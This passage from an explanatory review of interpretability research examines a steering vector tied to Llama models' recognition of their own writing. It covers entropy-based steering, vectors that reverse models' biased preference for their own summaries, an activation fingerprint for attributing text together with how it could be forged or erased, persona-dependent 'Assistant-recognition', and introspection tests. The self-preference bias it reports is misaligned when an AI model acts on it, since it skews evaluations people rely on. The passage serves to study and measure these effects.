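
| Tokens steered | Strongest push toward low entropy | Strongest push toward high entropy |
|---|---|---|
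| All tokens | About 0.99 for both authors | About 0.05 for both authors |
| Only those before the summary | 0.71 for human text; little change for the model's own | Lower |
| Only the summary | About 0.06 for the model's own; low for human text | About 0.06 for the model's own; low for human text |

Steering only the summary never made the model claim human text, and steering in either direction made it disown its own summaries. Coloring seemed to have the opposite effect, since coloring only a human text could make Llama3-8B-Instruct claim it. These results do not contradict each other because the experiments used different vectors, models and layers. They show that results from steering one set of tokens may not hold for another.

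Most of the direction's effect came from a part that tracks average entropy over the preceding context, not uncertainty at a single token. Asvin G. suggests this could explain the pattern, since the model could accumulate this information before it reaches the summary and use it when it answers.

Asvin G. and Lindsey had found that the same model's reports of prefilled words did not depend on its internal representations of entropy and surprise. In this experiment, however, an entropy direction moved authorship claims across almost their whole range. The claims cannot depend on low entropy alone, because the model denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it predicted with very little uncertainty. None of the entropy or surprise measures that Asvin G. tried correlated with the claims above about 0.6. He concludes that recognition depends on several signals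 and that any single direction captures only part of it.

The 2024 vector's control over authorship claims is weak evidence of what it represents, because a direction made from uncertainty can push those claims to nearly the same extremes as one made from authorship judgments. The details of the token-by-token pattern need to be replicated, since they come from only 40 summaries and one model.

### Attempts to reuse the method

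No one appears to have published a direct replication of the self-recognition vector in another model. The closest follow-up applied the same method to models' preference for their own writing.

*Manipulating self preference in LLMs* (Nguyen, Barzdukas and colleagues) followed the extraction steps almost exactly, including the use of the last ten tokens and the nuisance vector. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model in the same family, and contrasted cases where the model preferred its own summary with cases where the model preferred one by GPT-3.5. The model originally chose its own summary 77.5% of the time.

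Adding the layer 12 vector with a multiplier of 18 reversed about 85% of the choices that had favored GPT-3.5. Subtracting it corrected only about 26% of the biased choices. At layers 14 to 16, where the self-recognition vector had worked best, adding the new vectors increased self-preference, but subtracting them did not reduce it. The method transferred to a new behavior, but it did not give the clean control in both directions that Ackerman and Panickssery had reported. Nguyen and colleagues left zeroing out the vectors and testing on control tasks for later work.

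In the follow-up *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate bias from good judgment. Three other models voted on which summary was better, and a model's preference for its own summary counted as biased only if the majority disagreed. The best vectors reversed 97% of the biased choices. A prompt warning the model about self-preference reversed none, and additional training reversed 49%.

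The vectors also reversed many choices that the other models had rated correct. Those made by contrasting averages changed 87–93% of the cases in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary. Vectors found by optimization changed fewer of these cases in one setting, but still 47%. Like the self-recognition vector, these vectors mostly shifted the model's answers indiscriminately instead of improving its judgment. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that justified and unjustified self-preference may involve several directions, or may not correspond to directions at all.

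### Possible uses

Ackerman and Panickssery proposed using the vector to mark which turns of a conversation are the model's own, and as a warning signal, but both safety uses remain untested. Coloring is the best evidence for the marking idea, since it changed which texts the model claimed to have written without directly altering its answer. But in those experiments the model judged isolated texts and did not have to resist fake replies in a conversation. The researchers also did not measure whether marking would affect the quality of the model's work.

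Marking the model's turns could have side effects, because it would mean steering everything the model writes. When the researchers added the vector and asked for an example of an AI assistant, the model described a virtual assistant called Samantha that helps "me (a human)".

The warning signal would often be wrong if it relied on the vector's activity on a text, because that activity is only weakly related to whether the model will claim to have written it. Activity just before the model answers predicts the claim much better, but the researchers measured it while asking the model about authorship, which would not normally happen in use.

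Developers could also use steering to identify text a model has written. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ardoin and colleagues add a random vector, unrelated to self-recognition, to the model's activations as it writes. All but about 12 of the vector's 4,096 entries are zero. Adding it slightly changes the model's word choices, and when an unsteered copy of the model reads the text, its activations shift toward the same vector.

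The researchers steered two copies of a model with different random vectors and had each copy respond to 1,000 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on the activations identified with about 99% accuracy which copy had written a text. Comparing the activations with the two vectors, which required no training, was 84.6% accurate. After software paraphrased the texts, accuracy fell to 89.3% for the classifier and 77.8% for the comparison. The identifying signal was weaker in smaller models, and attribution became harder as the number of steered copies grew.

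The classifier reads the model's activations directly, so the model does not have to recognize its own writing. Checking a text requires access to the model's internals, which usually means the checker is its developer or someone with an openly released model. Detection falls to chance when a model from a different family wrote the text. The vector and the layer must also stay secret, because anyone who learned them could forge the fingerprint. Ardoin and colleagues have not yet tested the fingerprint against translation or deliberate attempts to erase it.

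## What the direction represents, and what it says about self-awareness

The self-recognition vector controls whether the model claims to have written a text. The vector may represent the model itself, but it could also have this effect by making the model more agreeable or more likely to answer "A", or by representing a style of writing. Ackerman and Panickssery tested several of these alternatives.

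### Agreement, letters and first-person words

If the vector represented agreement, adding it should make the model say yes to other questions too. The researchers tried this on an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognizing people's names. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect, which is good evidence that it doesn't represent agreement. Subtracting it had a modest effect when the multiplier was large enough, and another unrelated task gave similar results. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore prefer to think of the direction as "Self–Not Self" instead of "Self–Other", since "not self" has something in common with other kinds of negation. When subtracting the vector makes the model deny writing a text, part of the effect may be a general push toward "no", so these denials are less specific to self-recognition than the claims of authorship produced by adding it.

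The vector still pulled the model somewhat toward the letter A, despite the researchers' steps to remove this effect. They asked the model for the Roman numeral for one, with V as option A and I as option B. The unsteered model correctly chose B, but it chose A when the vector was added at a multiplier of 4. When the numeral I was option A, subtracting the vector changed the model's answer from A to B, even if the prompt listed option B first. The pull was weak and inconsistent. When the question asked for the numeral for five, a multiplier of 8 did not change the model's correct answer, B.

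A preference for the letter "A" cannot explain the main result. Adding the vector moved the model from A to B when option A was "I am not the author" and option B was "The author is myself". It also changed the model's answer from "Someone else's" to "Mine" in a question without lettered options.

The vector's pull toward the letter "A" weakens the evidence that it represents a self beyond authorship. When the prompt described Optimus Prime as a humanoid robot made by Tesla and asked who that is, the model normally chose "Someone else is", but with the vector added it chose "I am". Asked the same about the AI assistant made by Meta, it normally chose "I am", but subtracting the vector made it deny this. In both questions "I am" was option A, and the multiplier was again 4, so the pull toward "A" could have produced both changes. The appendix does not give either question with the options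 reversed.

Free-form answers avoid this problem. In its answer about Samantha, the steered model wrote as a human user, whereas without steering it had described Alexa in the third person. When steering was strong enough to produce nonsense, adding the vector made the model repeat "I" often, and subtracting it made the model repeat "it". Subtracting the vector also made the model abbreviate Maine as "Mn" instead of "Me". These examples suggest the vector is linked to first-person language. However, they are single answers, and a model calling itself human doesn't suggest that it has a stable idea of what it is.

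### Likely words and typical texts

Ackerman and Panickssery passed the vector through the Tuned Lens, a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, to see which tokens the vector promotes. A language model's last step turns the final layer's activations into a score for every possible token, but activations from earlier layers are not in a form that this step can use well. The Tuned Lens therefore first applies a simple translation to them, trained for each layer so that the resulting scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

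The list for the self-recognition vector included "my", "I" and "match", while the list for the opposite direction included "their", "different" and "other". The researchers also averaged the vectors built from summaries and from continuations. These vectors overlap only partly, but their average also favored words about self and other, which suggests that this contrast is part of what the vectors share.

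The researchers used the Tuned Lens to help choose this vector from the 320 candidates, so the sensible list of words it gives for the vector doesn't independently confirm what the vector represents. Also, every prompt used to make the vectors asked who wrote a text, with answers such as "Me" and "Someone else". The words about self and other could therefore reflect the answer the model was about to give, regardless of how it reached that answer.

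The texts that most activated the vector, however, included reassurance for someone who feels they have lost control of their life, praise for donating socks, and a giggling conversation on a shopping trip to Chanel. The texts with the most negative activations included irritable online comments, notes on how to light a plaque, and an abstract about computing research. One of them was about the "self-reference effect" in psychology, so a text does not activate the vector just by discussing the self. The model's repetition of "good" under very strong steering fits the cheerful tone of the texts with positive activations.

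Ackerman and Panickssery say that these are the kinds of text post-training teaches a chat model to produce and to avoid. That fits the rude comments, but developers do not train chat models to avoid technical subjects. The vector may partly track a warm, encouraging tone, which would usually be a sign that the model wrote the text in a dataset that includes Reddit posts. Researchers could check this by testing the vector on warm texts by people and dry texts by the model. If the vector followed tone in those cases, it would be a poor guide to authorship. Tone alone would still not explain why adding the vector changes the model's answer from "Someone else's" to "Mine".

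### From the text to the answer

The direction could represent style at one stage of the model's processing and the sense of "me" at another. The researchers measured how strongly each layer's activations lay along that layer's vector. On the tokens of a text, this measure was highest at layers 4 to 6, and it was higher for the model's own writing. The same pattern appeared when the prompt contained only the text and no question, and in the base model, which could not identify its own writing. The early layers therefore seem to respond to characteristics of the text, whether or not the model can use them to answer a question about authorship.

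When the prompt asked about authorship, another peak appeared around layer 16, at the output token and at the tag that marks the assistant's turn. At the output token, the correlation between the vector's activity and the probability of claiming the text rose quickly from layer 14 to layer 16 and then stayed high. This happened in the chat model on every dataset, but not in the base model or when the researchers left out the tags that show whose turn it is.

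Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model converts information about style into a decision, which it represents as something like "self" or "me". Zeroing out the vector after layer 16 has no effect, which fits this account. But the vectors at layers 5 and 16 are different, even though the researchers built them in the same way. Activity along the first and then the second does not establish that the early response causes the later decision. A direct test would be to remove the early vectors from the text and measure whether activity at layer 16 falls.

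The relationship between the text and the decision is also weak. The researchers averaged the layer 16 vector's activity over all layers and text tokens. The average was higher for the model's own texts than for human ones, by 0.0054 on SAD and 0.0061 on the Quora answers, and the base model showed a difference too. Only in the chat model did this activity correlate with the answers:

| Dataset | Activity on the model's own texts and probability of claiming them | Activity on human texts and probability of denying them |
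|---|---|---|
| SAD | 0.108 | −0.125 |
| Quora | 0.154 | −0.141 |

All four correlations have the expected sign and are unlikely to be due to chance, but each accounts for only about 1% to 2% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Averaging over so many layers and tokens may hide a stronger relationship at particular points.

### Separating style from the verdict

Because the researchers used only correct judgments, the vector mixes the style of a text with the model's verdict on it. Texts that the model misjudged could separate the two. Suppose the researchers averaged the activations for all four combinations:

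| Author | Model claims the text | Model denies the text |
|---|---|---|
| The model | *w* | *x* |
| A person | *y* | *z* |

Before scaling and the removal of the nuisance part, the published vector is *w* − *z*. An authorship direction would compare texts by different authors that received the same verdict, which gives ½[(*w* − *y*) + (*x* − *z*)]. A verdict direction would compare texts by the same author that received different verdicts, which gives ½[(*w* − *x*) + (*y* − *z*)]. These two directions add up to exactly *w* − *z*, so the published vector combines both, and the original data don't show how much each contributes.

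Ackerman and Panickssery had some of the missing cases in the pairs they discarded because the model got an A/B question wrong. A human text that the model claims as its own may be unusually similar to its writing, so the verdict direction would still contain some style. But the model judged these same texts correctly in the yes-or-no version, so comparing its activations for one text under two wordings that led to opposite verdicts would hold style constant. Steering with the authorship and verdict directions separately would then show which one changes the model's answers. This is worth doing because the two directions largely opposed each other in the tentative results of *Represented but misread*.

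Zhou and colleagues call the gap between a model's information and its answers "implicit territorial awareness". They gave Qwen3-8B 400 of its own texts, 400 by people and 400 by ChatGPT, and plotted its activations in two dimensions. The texts formed separate clusters by author. When the prompt also asked whether Qwen had written the text, its own texts were further from the rest, and the human and ChatGPT texts were harder to tell apart.

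The second result is more interesting because it suggests that the question leads the model to sort texts into "mine" and "not mine". The plotting method behind this result keeps similar points close together but can distort the distances between groups, so the size of a gap means little. Separate clusters alone are not evidence of awareness, because a model's activations also differ between French and English, and the base version of Llama3-8B responds differently to the chat model's texts without being able to identify who wrote them.

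Zhou and colleagues argue that the information gets lost when the final step compresses the activations into probabilities for words. This is unconvincing as a full explanation, because a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit, and models answer other yes-or-no questions well using the same final step. More likely, the model doesn't use what it has registered about the text when it answers.

### Recognizing the Assistant

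Even if a chat model connects a text's style with "me", it is unclear which character "me" refers to. Asvin G. studied this in June 2026 by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct play different characters. Post-training gives a chat model a default character, the Assistant persona, but a short instruction such as "You are a pirate" can replace it. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 such instructions. It then judged the summaries as each of the 22 characters and as the unmodified Assistant, and Asvin G. recorded the probability of the answer "Me".

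| Character judging | Character that wrote the summaries | Average probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | 0.85–0.88 |
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |

The same network wrote all of these summaries, so if the model were recognizing its own output, the Assistant should have claimed the pirate's summaries too. It did not, but it claimed a base model's summaries about as confidently as its own. Asvin G. concludes that self-recognition is really "Assistant-recognition", and that if the model has a self, it is the character that post-training shapes.

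He found that the Assistant was less likely to claim a character's text as its own when the character was more distinctive by two measures. One was the distance between the model's average activations as the character and as the Assistant, measured at layer 5 of 80. The other was an entropy gap, which is how much more uncertain the model was when it read the character's text as the Assistant than when it read it as the character. Across the 22 characters, the probability of "Me" correlated at −0.88 with distance and −0.81 with the entropy gap. The two measures correlated at 0.66 with each other.

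Distance and the entropy gap did not work as well when another character was the judge. For the most distinctive judges, such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor was a comparison with the Assistant:

Δ*H* = *H*(text read as the Assistant) − *H*(text read as the judge)

Here *H* is the average entropy over the text. The pirate tended to claim a text if the model was less uncertain reading it as the pirate than as the Assistant, regardless of who wrote it. Asvin G. also tried each of the other characters as the reference point in place of the Assistant. The Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but a poor one for judges that resembled it, such as the librarian.

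Which text the model identifies as its own depends on the character it is playing. Asvin G. speculates that the model weighs two hypotheses, that the current character wrote the text or that the Assistant did. His evidence is correlational, and he did not find the mechanism inside the model. Part of the pattern may also be ordinary role-play. A model told to play a pirate may claim pirate-like prose because the role requires it, without using any special ability to recognize itself.

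If the smaller model works similarly, this would explain several features of the 2024 vector. A direction for "sounds like the Assistant" should respond to encouraging prose, depend on the tags that mark the assistant's turn, and fail to separate one chat model's writing from another's. No one has yet checked this on Llama3-8B-Instruct. A simple test would be to tell the model it is a pirate and see whether the vector then responds to pirate-like text.

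Recognizing the Assistant may also be part of a more general ability to recognize authors. Asvin G. found that the 70-billion-parameter model could identify famous writers from short passages. It seemed to do this at the same layers and token positions where it judged whether writing was its own.

### Four meanings of self-awareness

People use "self-awareness" for at least four abilities: recognizing a style, representing "me", knowing one's situation, and introspection. The evidence is strongest for recognizing a style, though the model may be recognizing the style of AI assistants in general rather than its own.

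There is also some evidence that the model represents "me", in the limited sense of an internal state that links a text to a first-person claim. Coloring one of two texts with the vector can change which one the model identifies as its own, and the vector still has an effect when the question is worded differently. But this state might stand for "the Assistant wrote this" or only for the verdict "mine". The experiments do not show that the model has a lasting representation of itself that it uses for other purposes.

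None of Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments tests whether the model knows its situation, such as whether it is in training or in use.

Introspection means reporting one's own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in January 2026, sets out four conditions for it. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, so that the model is not just inferring the state from its earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, instead of turning the state directly into words.

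Self-recognition does not meet these conditions. The model judges a text it is given, as an outside reader could, and the question is about who wrote the text, not about the model's activations. Steering shows that an internal state affects the answer. But when the steered model falsely says it wrote a news report, nothing indicates that it has noticed the change to its activations.

Lindsey tested for that kind of noticing. He told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added a vector for a concept, such as text in all capitals. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. They could report it before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed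 and may have invented the other details in their descriptions. He did not directly show that the models represented their own states, and he does not address whether they have experiences.

It is unclear how many models have this ability. An independent researcher tried to repeat the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, injecting the concepts "love" and "all caps" at five strengths. None of the 400 trials met Lindsey's conditions, and the model never reported a thought in 80 trials without an injection. The model did not mention the concept after weak injections, and after strong ones it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. Differences in the models' post-training may explain the failure, but the researcher also ran the model at reduced numerical precision, used different software and tried only two concepts.

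Researchers could run a similar test with the self-recognition vector by adding it while a model reads a text, then asking the model whether anything has interfered with its judgment of who wrote the text. Trials with no vector and with random vectors of the same length would show how often the model answers yes for other reasons. The answers would count as introspection only if they distinguished the self-recognition vector from the random ones before the model had written anything about the text's author.
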